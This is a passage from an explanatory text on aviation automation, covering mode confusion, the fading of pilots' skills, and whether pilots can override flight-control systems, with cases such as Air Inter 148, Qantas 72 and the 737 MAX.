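An operator can also misunderstand automation because the same input has different effects in different modes. In mode confusion, the operator expects the system to respond as it would in a mode other than the current one. In the early 1990s, Nadine Sarter and David Woods studied pilots on automated flight decks and found that experienced pilots who managed routine flights well could have gaps in their knowledge of how the modes worked. The pilots sometimes missed a mode change, especially when the automation had made it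 without a direct command.

On the evening of 20 January 1992, an Air Inter Airbus A320 was approaching Strasbourg with 96 people on board. The crew had planned to use the instrument landing system on one runway, but the controller warned them of a delay. They switched to a simpler approach to the other runway, using a radio beacon that gave them direction and distance but not height. Radar guidance left them slightly out of line at the start of this approach, so both pilots were busy with their sideways position. The captain had noted the planned descent angle of 3.3 degrees.

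The autopilot could follow either an angle of descent or a vertical speed. Both modes used the same control and display window, according to *Airbus A320-111*, an account by the FAA, the US aviation regulator. In the angle mode, "-3.3" meant a descent of 3.3 degrees, while "-33" in the vertical speed mode meant a descent of 3,300 feet per minute. A label near the number showed which mode was active.

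The aircraft left 5,000 feet shortly before 18:20 UTC and descended at 3,300 feet per minute. By 18:20:19 it was about 550 feet below the minimum altitude for that point. Two seconds later the captain said they would have to watch that it didn't descend, but the first officer was talking about lining up with the runway, and neither pilot acted on the descent. At 18:20:36 an automatic voice called out "two hundred", the height above the ground in feet. A second later the aircraft hit a mountainside at 2,620 feet. It should have been at about 4,300 feet by then, according to the University of Bielefeld's *The Air Inter A320 Accident near Strasbourg*. Eighty-seven people died. The autopilot was engaged until at least the second before impact.

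The crew could have read the mode label, the altitude or the rate of descent. But the navigation screen showed their sideways position clearly on a map and had no equivalent picture of their height above the terrain. Both pilots were also new to the A320, with about 160 and 60 hours on it. The Commission of Investigation cited an estimate that pilots need about 800 hours on a new-generation aircraft to form a clear idea of what they do and don't know about it.

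The commission thought the crew had probably confused the two modes, but never established this for certain. It considered a fault in the autopilot's control panel very improbable, but could not rule one out. In all the scenarios it thought likely, the crew did not notice a grossly abnormal descent. It also learned that errors of this kind were common in A320 training and had caused a few dangerous situations in service.

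Its findings on the cockpit design are less consistent. The analysis says the commission was "totally unable" to show a direct causal link between the layout and the accident. Yet *Recommendations relating to the ergonomics of the aircraft-crew interface* calls aspects of the design a contributory factor that could play a part again. The second judgement is reasonable even without proof of what happened that night, because pilots elsewhere had made the same mistake. The display now shows a descent of 3,300 feet per minute as "-3300", which is hard to mistake for 3.3 degrees.

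### Is poor feedback the real fault?

In *The "Problem" of Automation*, the cognitive scientist Donald Norman (1989) argued that the fault in accidents like China Airlines 006 lies in automation that doesn't keep people informed, not in too much automation. He asks the reader to imagine two captains, one who hands control to an autopilot and one who hands it to a first officer. Neither captain is flying anymore, so both are equally out of the loop. But a first officer who had to keep turning the wheel further would probably mention it, and the captain would start looking for the cause.

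Norman also describes a flight on which an autopilot corrected for a serious fuel leak without alerting the crew. The second officer told the captain that the level was dropping in a tank that was not supposed to be in use, although he didn't yet know why. The captain then noticed that the control wheel was turned to one side. When the crew disconnected the autopilot, the aircraft began to roll. The second officer's remark had made the crew aware of the problem while they still had time to respond.

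His other case involved no automation. A small airliner crashed on Cape Cod in 1979 after its captain became incapacitated during the approach. The captain had rarely answered the first officer's calls even when he was well, so his silence didn't alert the first officer. In an earlier simulator study at United Airlines, captains had pretended to be subtly incapacitated during an approach, and a quarter of the aircraft hit the ground. These cases show that a lack of feedback can be enough to put a crew out of the loop, though not that good feedback is enough to prevent it.

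His argument works best for hidden corrections and hidden modes. An autopilot that reported its growing use of the control wheel would have warned the captain of China Airlines 006 more than a minute before he disconnected it. The change to the A320 display also improved feedback without changing the amount of automation.

The driving studies are harder for Norman to explain. Drivers using partial automation look away from the road even though many of the hazards that matter are in plain view. Parasuraman's participants caught the failures when monitoring was their only job, so the information was good enough for someone who looked at it. Endsley and Kiris considered whether changes in feedback explained their results, but judged passive processing more likely. The review *Humans and Automation* gives a broader explanation than Norman's, in which how well people monitor depends on how noticeable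 the indicators are, how heavy their workload is, and how reliable and consistent the automation has been.

Norman admits that in all his cases the information was technically available but nobody attended to it. The autopilots moved the same control wheels that the pilots used, in full view of the crew. He therefore wants feedback that is continuous but not annoying, like conversation between colleagues, though he says nobody knew how to build it. It would be easy to write a program that reports one known problem, such as an unusual turn of the wheel, but recognising an unforeseen problem and raising it at the right moment would take a machine with a much better understanding of the aircraft. He proposes making automation either less or more intelligent, because he thinks the current middle level is the worst.

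More alarms are a poor substitute for knowing what the system is doing. Air Inter 148 had no ground proximity warning system, which alerts a crew when the aircraft is about to hit terrain. According to the FAA, the airline had decided against fitting one after trials of early versions in the 1970s produced many false alarms, and French rules did not require it. By 1992 the system had improved and the airline was buying it for its A320s, but had not begun installing it. On Air France 447, a warning sounded for almost a minute without either pilot acting on it.

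In a later essay on automated cars, Norman puts more weight on complacency. He writes that automation is most dangerous when it does nearly all of the job, because after hundreds or thousands of hours without trouble, its supervisors come to expect it to do the rest. Better feedback can show them what is wrong, but only if something makes them look. While writing his original paper, Norman took part in an informal re-run of the fuel leak in a NASA flight simulator. The second officer had read the report of the real incident but still didn't notice that the control wheel had turned.

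## Which skills fade when automation does the work?

To fly without automation, pilots need hand-eye skills to read the instruments and move the controls so that the aircraft holds its height, speed and course. They also need cognitive skills, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position, planning the next step and recognising a failed instrument. Bainbridge expected both kinds of skill to fade with disuse. Researchers have mostly found that the cognitive skills fade more, but they disagree about how well the hand-eye skills last.

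### Four months without practice

The comparison goes back to an experiment that Robert Mengelkoch, Jack Adams and Charles Gainer described in a 1960 report and apparently again in a better-known 1971 paper. *Degradation of Learned Skills* (Gardlin and Sitterley, 1972) says the participants were 26 undergraduates who learned to fly in a Link trainer, an early flight simulator, though later accounts of the experiment call them pilots. After four hours of classes, they flew the same 50-minute mission five or ten times, then flew it again after about four months without practice.

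The researchers marked each step of a procedure right or wrong, and worked out the loss as

loss = 100 × (errors after the break − errors before it) / errors possible

The students who had flown ten times lost 16.5% on procedures, and those who had flown five times lost 20.1%. Both groups' control of the aircraft declined less. The five-flight group became significantly worse at holding altitude, bank and airspeed, but the ten-flight group became worse only at holding airspeed. Both groups needed two to four flights to regain their earlier standard of control.

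Other researchers found similar results. In a simulated spaceflight experiment reviewed by Gawron (2019) in *The Doing*, people's continuous control of the vehicle got only moderately worse in the first three months without practice, but their handling of procedures was much worse after one month.

Gardlin and Sitterley doubt that these are two distinct kinds of task, and think the difference lies mostly in how the tasks are organised. A person steering towards a target sees the error all the time, and each correction leads into the next, whereas one switch on a panel may give no clue to which switch comes next. William Prophet came to a similar view in a 1976 review that Gawron quotes. One of Mengelkoch's results fits this explanation. His students lost only 10 or 11% on the procedures they carried out while flying, but 21 to 28% on those they carried out separately, perhaps because flying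 reminded them what to do.

### Sixteen airline pilots

Unlike Mengelkoch's students, who stopped flying altogether, airline pilots keep working, but they spend much of their time watching a machine fly. In a 2014 study, Stephen Casner of NASA's Ames Research Center and three colleagues tested whether that is enough to keep pilots' skills up. *Use It or Lose It* (Werfelman, 2015) summarises the study, in which 16 volunteer Boeing 747-400 pilots from US airlines flew a full simulator. They had nearly 18,000 flying hours each on average. All had learned to fly by hand on basic instruments, but only two still practised this at least sometimes without the flight director, a display that shows the pilot which way to steer.

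The pilots flew an arrival on autopilot, then by hand with the flight director, and finally by hand without it. They also flew an approach and a missed approach (the climb away from an abandoned landing) by hand, with and without the flight director. Casner's team counted an error if a pilot strayed more than 10 knots from the assigned speed, more than 300 feet from the assigned altitude, or far enough off course to push the needle to the end of its scale.

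By that standard, most of the pilots could still fly by hand. On the approach without the flight director, one of the 16 went too far to the side and two went too far above or below the descent path. Those pilots noticed quickly and broke off the approach. The clearest weakness was speed on the missed approach, where the pilots failed to meet 2 of 32 speed targets with the flight director and 12 of 32 without it. Airspeed was also the only thing Mengelkoch's better-trained students had become worse at holding.

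The team then took away the flight management computer, which follows the route and shows the aircraft's position on a map. The pilots had to navigate by radio beacon instead, which all of them had learned and none still practised. All but one could tune the beacon, and all but one could fly to it. They had more trouble afterwards:

- Four did not set the final approach course printed on their chart.
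- Four read out a descent from the chart and then did not make it.
- Three went below the minimum altitude.
- Seven misplaced the point at which they had to abandon the landing.
- Six flew the wrong heading as they climbed away.

Only one pilot completed the exercise without an error of this kind. The pilots remembered how to work the equipment but did not keep checking where they were and what came next, which the computer normally does for them.

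Casner's team also secretly disabled the system that warns of instrument failures, then made instruments fail. The table shows how many of the 16 pilots responded in each way.

| Response | Altimeter lags | Heading indicator is off | All airspeed readings are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said something was wrong | 16 | 15 | 16 |
| Checked other instruments | 11 | 10 | 15 |
| Diagnosed the fault | 13 | 9 | 15 |
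| Left the assigned altitude or heading, or came close to a stall | 12 | 6 | 15 |

Almost every pilot noticed each failure. But when the altimeter or heading indicator failed, about a third of the pilots never looked at the other cockpit instruments that still gave the right reading. When all the airspeed readings failed, which is roughly what the crew of Air France 447 faced, 15 pilots followed the false reading until the stall warning went off. Half the pilots had no more than two stall warnings, but one had 13. At the first warning, 14 pilots lowered the nose and only five added thrust. The seven pilots who said their airline training at least sometimes included puzzling instrument readings did no better than the others.

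An experimenter asked the pilots what they were thinking about roughly every two minutes, except during the failures. Their thoughts were unrelated to the flight 20.0% of the time on autopilot, 11.7% when they flew by hand with the flight director, and 6.9% when they flew by hand without it. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and had more stall warnings (0.76). Mind-wandering did not correlate significantly with hand-flying errors.

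Casner and his colleagues think that pilots who stop following what the automation is doing gradually lose the cognitive skills it has taken over. This is plausible, but easily distracted pilots might also navigate badly during the test even if they had kept up their skills. Testing 16 pilots once can't separate these explanations. Eleven of the pilots at least sometimes practised hand-flying with the flight director, but none practised navigating by beacon, so some of the gap between their hand-eye and cognitive skills may reflect how much they had practised each.

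### Does hand-flying fade too?

Other researchers are more worried about hand-flying. Ebbatson (2009), in *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners*, tested 66 pilots from one airline just after they had passed their licence checks. In a Boeing 737 simulator, each pilot flew an approach by hand with one engine shut down, a changing crosswind and no flight director. Cloud then hid the runway, so they had to climb away on the remaining engine. An examiner rated 78% of the pilots good and the other 22% tolerable but weak.

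Pilots who had flown more approaches by hand in the past month held their airspeed more steadily (the correlation between approaches and variation in speed was −0.44). They also tended to move the controls less, like Bainbridge's experienced operators. Total flying hours were not significantly related to any measure of performance. Ebbatson concluded that recent practice matters more than practice earlier in a career.

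His statistics support this less strongly than they appear to. He seems to have used one-tailed tests for recent practice and stricter two-tailed tests for long-term manual experience, since a correlation of −0.38 has a p-value of 0.005 in one analysis and 0.010 in the other. If both analyses used two-tailed tests, 5 of the 74 measures would be significantly related to recent practice and 6 to long-term experience, while chance alone would produce three or four in each. The airspeed result would remain significant, and it is the only one of these eleven that measures what the aircraft did rather than how the pilot moved the controls. But pilots partly choose how often to fly by hand, and those who are good at it may choose to do it more.

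Ebbatson suggested repeating the study with long-haul pilots, who land much less often. Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Juergen Hoermann compared long-haul and short-haul pilots in *Flying the Needles* (2016). A European airline picked 126 of its pilots at random, which avoids the risk that only confident pilots volunteer. They flew an approach to Munich by hand in simulated gusts and low cloud, without a flight director. The later paper by Haslbeck, Hoermann and Gontar (2018), in *Stirring the Pot*, gives these averages for the four groups:

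| Group | Pilots | Landings in the past 30 days | Years since flight school |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-haul first officers | 39 | 16.1 | 5.8 |
| Short-haul captains | 30 | 16.6 | 18.1 |
| Long-haul first officers | 28 | 2.4 | 12.2 |
| Long-haul captains | 29 | 3.5 | 24.4 |

The short-haul captains had left flight school about six years earlier than the long-haul first officers, but had made nearly seven times as many recent landings. This helps separate the effect of recent practice from the effect of time since training. The long-haul pilots were less accurate, and whether a pilot flew short-haul or long-haul was the best predictor of accuracy. Haslbeck and Hoermann concluded that recent practice mattered more than total hours or time since flight school.

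The main difficulty in comparing the short-haul and long-haul pilots is that the short-haul pilots flew the Airbus A320 and the long-haul pilots flew the much heavier A340. Airbus designed the two to handle alike, but they aren't identical. The long-haul pilots moved the stick more, and more often in two directions at once, as one might expect from people who are out of practice. According to the 2018 paper, the aircraft could also be responsible.

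### Why the results seem to conflict

Haslbeck's and Casner's teams set very different standards for an error. Haslbeck's team measured each pilot's distance from the approach path in dots, the marks on the cockpit display. During the most demanding part of the approach, short-haul pilots averaged 0.12 to 0.18 dots off, depending on the direction and their style of flying. Long-haul pilots averaged 0.24 to 0.41 dots off, about twice as far, but they were usually well within the one dot that the licensing standard allows. Casner's team counted only deviations that pushed the needle to the end of its scale, so it would have recorded no error for either group.

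A pilot's average can hide a brief, large deviation. *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots* (Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, 2014) looked at the furthest each pilot strayed. Seven of 27 long-haul captains went outside the one-dot limit at some point, compared with 2 of 30 short-haul first officers. These pilots were probably part of the same group of 126, so the result is not independent confirmation. Still, some long-haul captains would have failed a licence check on that approach, even though the averages look safe.

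Casner's team also had no group of well-practised pilots for comparison. They found no significant link between recent practice and hand-flying on the arrival or approach, but only two of their pilots practised without the flight director, so they had little chance of finding one. Ebbatson's pilots varied more in how much they had recently practised, and their task was harder because one engine was off.

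The studies' results therefore agree more than their conclusions suggest. Experienced pilots who rarely fly by hand become less precise, particularly with airspeed. Most can still fly an ordinary approach safely, but they have less spare capacity for a difficult one. Their mistakes in navigating and handling failed instruments are more serious, though the evidence comes mainly from Casner's 16 pilots. All of these researchers used simulators, and none randomly assigned pilots to years of heavy or light automation, so they cannot show how much of the difference automation caused.

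### Losing a skill and never learning it

Pilots may fail a test because they have forgotten a skill or because they never learned it. The operator who pressed the wrong buttons at Davis-Besse had never used that system, so he had no skill to lose. Air France 447 isn't simply a case of skills fading either, since the crew had not trained for what they faced.

A faded skill and one that was never learned can look different in retraining. Gardlin and Sitterley found that people typically regained their old standard in less than half as many practice runs as they had first needed. Someone who never had the skill has to learn it from the beginning.

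How well people first learned a skill also affects whether they can still use it after a long gap. Prophet found that the amount people lose depends mostly on the length of the gap, and much less on how good they were before it. If two pilots score 95 and 80 on a test with a pass mark of 75, and both lose 15 points over the same period, the first still passes with 80 but the second fails with 65. This advantage may not last. In a 1958 experiment that Gawron describes, people who had practised a tracking task for eight hours did no better two years later than people who had practised for one hour.

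The first people to supervise an automated system can therefore make it look safer than it is, because they usually did the job by hand before and may still manage when the automation fails. An airline that tested only these pilots could conclude that watching the automation was enough to maintain their skills, and reduce manual flight training. Their successors would start with weaker skills and might fail after the same gap in practice. Bainbridge raised this concern about process plants in 1983. Casner and his colleagues similarly warn that their results come from pilots thoroughly trained in hand-flying and may not hold if airlines reduce that training.

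To find out whether a pilot has lost a skill, researchers need to know how good the pilot was to begin with. The FAA ran such a study on new private pilots, retesting them 8, 16 and 24 months after they qualified. Ebbatson proposed a similar study of airline pilots as they move from older aircraft to highly automated ones. Airlines can't use seniority to identify who learned to fly by hand. Some senior pilots in his sample had spent almost their whole careers on highly automated aircraft, while some younger ones had started out flying older types for small airlines and freight companies.

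## Who has the last word when the pilot and the automation disagree?

A pilot may know exactly what the aircraft is doing and have the skill to correct it, but still find that it does not respond. On many modern airliners, the cockpit controls send electrical signals to computers, which move the control surfaces, so engineers can program limits on what a pilot can make the aircraft do. Engineers call these limits flight envelope protection. The envelope is the range of speeds, angles and loads within which the aircraft can fly safely.

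The most important limit is on the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. A wing produces more lift as this angle increases, but beyond a critical angle it stalls. Protection software compares the measured angle with a threshold and lowers the nose if the aircraft gets too close to a stall. Other limits stop the aircraft from banking too steeply or turning so sharply that the load could damage it.

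### Hard and soft limits

Airbus uses hard limits, which a pilot cannot exceed while they are active. In normal operation, the computers of an A320 limit the load to 2.5 g (two and a half times the aircraft's weight) and the bank to 67 degrees, however far the pilot moves the stick. Boeing has preferred soft limits. On its 777, the control wheel resists attempts to bank beyond about 35 degrees, but the pilot can go further by using more force.

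The case for hard limits is that a pilot in an emergency can pull the stick all the way back at once, without having to feel for the edge of a stall. But Air France 447 had just lost the airspeed data that its hard limit depended on, so the stall protection was off when the pilot pulled the nose up. With the limit active, the same pull should not have stalled the aircraft.

Supporters of soft limits argue that designers cannot foresee every emergency, and that a pilot may need to risk damaging the aircraft to save it. On China Airlines 006, the captain pulled out of the dive at about 5 g, twice the load that Airbus would allow. This bent the wings permanently and tore off parts of the tail, but the aircraft landed. The example also gives some support to hard limits, because a hard limit on bank might have kept the aircraft from rolling over in the first place.

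### What the protection did on the Hudson

US Airways Flight 1549 is the best-known case of a hard limit helping a pilot. The A320 came down on the Hudson River on 15 January 2009, and all 155 people on board survived. *Loss of Thrust in Both Engines After Encountering a Flock of Birds* (NTSB, 2010) attributes the captain's trouble holding his intended speed during the descent partly to high workload, stress and "task saturation". Flying slowly without engine thrust put him at risk of stalling just above the water, but the hard limit let him pull the stick fully back without stalling.

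The flight software also limited what the captain could do during the Hudson landing. Just before touchdown, a pilot normally raises the nose to slow the descent, a manoeuvre called the flare. *Sully's Flare on the Hudson*, a discussion on a pilots' forum, quotes a passage of the NTSB report that describes an Airbus simulation of the landing. The simulation indicated that the software had weakened the captain's nose-up commands in the last 50 feet. The aircraft touched down at an angle of attack of 13 to 14 degrees, below the maximum of 17.5 degrees for its weight and configuration.

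The FAA's *Airbus SAS A320-214* states more strongly that the protection "inhibited the flare". The NTSB's wording is more accurate because the nose did rise, though less than the captain commanded. Airbus's training did not cover this effect, and the NTSB recommended that airlines teach it. A pilot who knew about it could aim for a higher approach speed to leave more room for the flare. On balance, the protection probably helped the captain, because an overloaded pilot would struggle to judge the last three degrees before a stall.

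### The thrust system that SAS did not know about

On 27 December 1991, Scandinavian Airlines Flight 751 took off from Stockholm with 129 people on board. Ice that the ground crew had missed broke off the wings of the MD-81 and damaged the fan blades of both engines. Twenty-five seconds into the flight, the right engine began to surge, meaning the airflow through it repeatedly broke down, causing bangs and violent jerks. Reducing thrust normally stops a surge.

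The aircraft had a function, later named Automatic Thrust Restoration, that could increase thrust automatically. The FAA's *McDonnell Douglas MD-81* explains that many airlines cut thrust sharply after take-off to reduce noise, and the aircraft might start to descend if an engine then failed. SAS did not use this procedure, but the manufacturer fitted the function as standard. It came on when the two engines differed by at least 0.25 in pressure ratio, a measure of thrust, and by at least 7% in fan speed. The first surge produced differences of 0.286 and 19.4%.

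Another weakness of the design was that a single clutch drove both throttle levers, so the function had to advance both, including the one for the engine in trouble. The people who approved the design had assumed that more throttle on a failed engine would do no harm. They had not considered an engine that was surging but still running.

The Swedish Board of Accident Investigation's *Air Traffic Accident on 27 December 1991 at Gottrora, AB county* (1993) reports that the levers began to move forward about ten seconds after the first surge. Some eight seconds later the captain pulled the right lever back slightly, but the system kept increasing thrust on both engines as the aircraft climbed. The left engine then began to surge too, but the pilots never noticed. Both engines broke up within two seconds of each other, 78 seconds after the captain had begun to raise the nose for take-off. The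 crew glided to a field, where the aircraft broke into three pieces, but nobody died.

The pilots were allowed to overrule this function and could do so easily, by holding the throttle levers by hand or pressing a switch on either lever to disconnect the automatic throttle. But nobody at SAS knew the function existed. The manuals described it under headings about noise abatement and the autopilot's take-off mode. No warning lamp showed that it was active, so the crew would have had to notice a changed abbreviation on a display, a different lit button or the movement of the levers.

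The board concluded that both engines would probably have kept working if the crew had reduced the right engine's thrust far enough and left the left one alone. But knowing about the function may not have been enough. The pilots had no training in engine surges, and in a simulator trial, reaching the first action on the checklist took about as long as the engines had lasted. Their instructions also warned against acting hastily, because a crew at Kegworth in England had shut down the wrong engine in 1989. The captain's cautious reduction was consistent with that advice.

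### Nine seconds without braking at Warsaw

An Airbus A320 slows down on the runway with its wheel brakes, ground spoilers (wing panels that destroy lift) and thrust reversers, which redirect engine thrust forwards. Spoilers and reversers can be deadly if they deploy fully in the air. When a reverser deployed in flight on a Lauda Air Boeing 767 in May 1991, all 223 people on board died. The A320, already in service by then, had an interlock to prevent this, which blocked both systems unless set conditions were met. The reversers would work only when weight had compressed both main landing gear legs. The spoilers needed either that or wheels turning faster than 72 knots on both sides.

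On 14 September 1993, Lufthansa Flight 2904 landed at Warsaw in heavy rain. Other aircraft had reported sudden changes of wind, so the crew came in about 20 knots faster than usual, and they also had a strong tailwind. The pilot banked to the right to counter a crosswind, and the right wheels touched first, 770 metres along a 2,800-metre runway. According to the *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw, 1994), the bump misled the crew into thinking the wheels on both sides had touched down.

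The left landing gear did not compress until nine seconds after the first contact, 755 metres further along the runway. The spoilers and reversers began to work only then, and the wheel brakes, which depended on wheel speed, took about four seconds more. The pilot had been pressing the brakes since the first contact and had asked his colleague to help. The aircraft left the runway at 72 knots and hit an embankment, and two people died.

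The commission found that the crew was "unable to override the lock-out" of the spoilers and reversers, even in an emergency. It still named the crew's decisions as the cause and treated the design as an influence on their actions. That ranking seems right, because the tailwind was well above the aircraft's 10-knot limit and the crew could have abandoned the landing. But the design also mattered. The commission calculated that the aircraft would have needed roughly 310 metres more to stop, less than half the distance it covered between the two contacts. With spoilers and reversers from the first contact, it might have stayed on the runway, or at least hit the embankment much more slowly.

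The commission asked Airbus to study an emergency override. It would help a crew if the computers failed to detect that the plane was on the ground, but it would also let a mistaken crew deploy a reverser in the air. Engineers face the same choice with interlocks in industrial plants.

### Two dives on Qantas 72

On 7 October 2008, the captain of Qantas Flight 72 reacted immediately and correctly, but his response had no effect for almost two seconds. The Airbus A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet with 315 people on board. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *In-flight upset* (2011) traces the accident to the way the flight control computers handled angle-of-attack measurements.

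Three separate units supplied the measurement. The computers normally used the average of the first two. If one of these suddenly disagreed with the others, they kept using the last good value for 1.2 seconds and then accepted the next reading as valid. This dealt well with a single false spike. But on this flight the first unit sent several, and a second spike was present just as the 1.2 seconds ran out. The bureau's reconstruction of the first dive uses a false reading of 50.6 degrees from the first unit and a correct one of 2.3 degrees from the second. The computers averaged them:

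(50.6 + 2.3) / 2 ≈ 26 degrees

At that angle the wing would have been stalling, so the stall protection moved the elevators, the tail surfaces that pitch the aircraft up or down, 4 degrees nose-down. Another function, meant to counter the nose's tendency to rise at high speed, added 6 degrees. The captain pulled back immediately, but his sidestick had no effect on pitch for about 1.8 seconds. In a weaker second dive less than three minutes later, it had no effect for about 2.8 seconds.

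The aircraft lost only about 150 feet before it began to respond, but the first dive threw almost everyone who was not wearing a seat belt against the ceiling. At least 119 people were hurt, 12 of them seriously.

The ATSB thought it very unlikely that the same flaw could have led to anything worse. Below 500 feet, the protection acted only if the high reading lasted two seconds, and the computers rejected any unit whose spike lasted more than one second. This was also the only such dive in over 28 million flight hours on the A330 and the similar A340, which is a good record for a hard limit, and Airbus has since rewritten the software. However, no extra skill or knowledge would have let the captain stop the first dive sooner, whereas a soft limit might have let him resist it by pulling harder.

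### Four tests of effective authority

In each of these accidents the pilots had formal authority, since the captain of an airliner is responsible for the flight and may do what an emergency requires. They lacked effective authority for different reasons. The SAS crew didn't know about the function that was counteracting them and didn't recognise what it was doing. The Qantas captain had no time, because the dive had already caused the damage before his controls worked again. The Warsaw crew had no physical way to release the spoilers and reversers.

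None of the three investigations sets out a general test, but together they suggest four conditions. To overrule an automatic function, an operator must:

- know that the function exists;
- recognise that it is acting;
- have enough time to respond;
- have a control that physically works in that situation.

An operator who misses even one of these four conditions does not have the last word, even if the manual grants it. An override is therefore less likely to succeed than any single condition is to be met. If a crew had a 90% chance of meeting each condition, and the four were independent, it would meet all of them only about 66% of the time (0.9⁴). In practice they are not independent, because a crew that doesn't know about a function will take longer to recognise it, and during the delay the aircraft may reach a speed at which the controls no longer work.

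### The 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines, mounted further forward than those of earlier 737s, which changed how the aircraft handled at high angles of attack. Without a correction, pilots would have needed less force to keep raising the nose than the rules required, so Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. Like envelope protection, MCAS pushed the nose down in response to a high angle of attack, but it was not envelope protection in the strict sense because its purpose was to make the controls feel right.

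MCAS moved the stabiliser, the large horizontal surface of the tail. Pilots adjust, or trim, the stabiliser with electric switches on the control column so that they don't have to keep pulling or pushing the column. The column itself moves only the elevators, which are hinged to the back of the stabiliser. If the stabiliser is far enough out of position, especially at high speed, the elevators can't fully make up for it.

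The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one of them on any flight. If that sensor wrongly showed a high angle while the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps up, MCAS could move the stabiliser by as much as 2.5 degrees in about ten seconds. A pilot could stop it with the electric trim switches, but it could start again five seconds after the pilot released them. On earlier 737s, pulling the column back stopped the stabiliser from trimming nose-down. MCAS was supposed to work while the pilot was pulling back, so Boeing disabled this cutout for it, which removed the most instinctive way to resist it.

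On 29 October 2018, a sensor on Lion Air Flight 610 read about 21 degrees too high after take-off from Jakarta. Most pilots did not know about MCAS at the time, as Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* notes. The captain countered MCAS more than 20 times with the trim switches, then handed control to the first officer, who trimmed back too little. The aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. A different crew had faced the same fault on the same aircraft the evening before. Helped by a third pilot in the cockpit, they turned off the electric trim with two cutout switches and flew on to their destination.

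In September 2019 the NTSB reported that Boeing's safety assessment of MCAS, the 737 MAX system that automatically moved the stabiliser, had assumed pilots would recognise an unwanted movement, immediately trim against it and, if necessary, follow the existing procedure for a runaway stabiliser. Boeing had tested this assumption in a simulator by moving only the stabiliser. It had not simulated the sensor failure that would cause the movement and also set off a stall warning that shakes the control column, along with alerts about airspeed and altitude.

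A US House committee reported in 2020 that federal guidance assumed pilots would respond within four seconds. In a Boeing simulator test, a company test pilot had taken more than ten seconds and had judged the result catastrophic. The four-second assumption is therefore a poor basis for predicting how quickly an ordinary crew will respond, particularly when dealing with several alarms.

### Why the cutout switches were not enough

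The crew of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 had more information than the Lion Air crew. After the Lion Air crash, regulators ordered airlines to give pilots Boeing's instructions for handling unwanted stabiliser movement, but did not require formal training. The instructions were to use the cutout switches, with a note that pilots could first use electric trim to relieve the force on the column. The NTSB points out that four months before the Ethiopian crash, Boeing had sent information on MCAS to every airline flying the MAX.

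On 10 March 2019, shortly after the aircraft left Addis Ababa, the left sensor jumped to about 75 degrees while the right one showed about 15. The NTSB found that an object, most likely a bird, had knocked off the sensor's vane. Data in the Ethiopian authorities' preliminary report show what happened to the stabiliser, on a scale where lower numbers mean more nose-down trim:

| Time after MCAS first acted | What happened | Stabiliser position |
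|---|---|---|
| 0 to 9 seconds | MCAS acts for the first time | 4.6 to 2.1 |
| 12 seconds | The pilots trim nose-up, briefly | 2.4 |
| 20 seconds | MCAS acts again | 0.4 |
| 28 seconds | The pilots trim nose-up for longer | 2.3 |
| 35 seconds | The first officer calls for the cutout switches | 2.3 |
| 41 seconds | MCAS sends a third command, with no effect | 2.3 |

The switches worked as intended, but they left the stabiliser about halfway between its original position and the lowest point it had reached, and the pilots now had no electric trim to bring it back. *Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302* explains that one of the switches on earlier 737s could disable automatic trim while leaving the pilots' electric trim working, whereas on the MAX the switches cut off both.

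The pilots were left with a wheel beside each seat, which turns the stabiliser's mechanism through cables. According to the Aviation Safety Network, the captain asked the first officer to try it, and after several seconds of intense effort he replied that it was not working. The wheel needed too much force because the engines were still close to take-off thrust and the aircraft had accelerated past its maximum operating speed, so the air pressed harder on the tail. The pilots were also holding the elevators up to keep the nose from dropping, which increased the load on the mechanism. Easing the column forward would have made the wheel easier to turn, but would also have put the aircraft into a dive close to the ground.

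The pilots were pulling on the column with 80 to 110 pounds of force. About two and a half minutes after they had used the cutout switches, the recorder shows two short electric trim inputs, so they must have turned the power back on. The inputs moved the stabiliser only from 2.1 to 2.3. Five seconds later MCAS moved it to 1.0, and the aircraft dived into the ground, killing all 157 people on board.

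Investigators disagree about how much the crew could have done. According to AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error* (2023), the Ethiopian report blamed only Boeing and called the dive "unrecoverable". French and US authorities criticised the report harshly, and the NTSB argued that the crew could have recovered by following the existing procedures. This is probably true in the sense that a crew that reduced thrust early and trimmed fully before using the cutout switches would have kept control. But this crew identified the problem and reached for the right switches within about 35 seconds, and by then the switches could no longer restore a usable aircraft. An override that works only if the pilots take the steps in the right order, within seconds and with a false stall warning shaking the column, is weak evidence that they have the last word.

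When the FAA cleared the 737 MAX to fly again in November 2020, it required changes to MCAS. The system now compares both angle-of-attack sensors and does not act if they disagree. It can act only once for each high reading, and it can't move the stabiliser too far for the pilots to hold the nose up with the column alone.

### Would one pilot be enough?

Aircraft manufacturers have proposed letting one pilot fly alone during parts of the cruise while the other sleeps, possibly as a step towards single-pilot airliners. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) studied whether this could be as safe as having two pilots at the controls, and concluded that nobody could sufficiently demonstrate that it would be with current cockpits. AFM's *European Regulator Rules Out Single-Pilot Airline Operations Amid Safety Concerns* (2025) lists the main risks as incapacitation, fatigue, drowsiness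 and the loss of cross-checking.

EASA had already moved its target for a decision on reduced crews from 2027 to 2030, according to Mexico Business News' *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030*. The agency wants to develop and test a "smart cockpit" first, AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single Pilot Operations Research* (2025) reports.

The study was about safety in general, but a second pilot also affects who has the last word. On Ethiopian 302, the first officer called for the cutout switches. The nose rose when both pilots pulled on the column and fell when only one did, so a lone pilot would have lost control sooner. The Lion Air flight that landed safely had three pilots in the cockpit.

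A smart cockpit would also monitor the pilot's alertness and look for signs of incapacitation. If it acts on what it detects, its designers must decide whether the pilot can overrule it. Without an override, a faulty sensor could lock out a healthy pilot, as false data did for two seconds on Qantas 72, but with one, a confused pilot could switch off the help. When two pilots are awake, one can check the other's condition by looking across.

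## When should operators be prevented from overriding a safety system?

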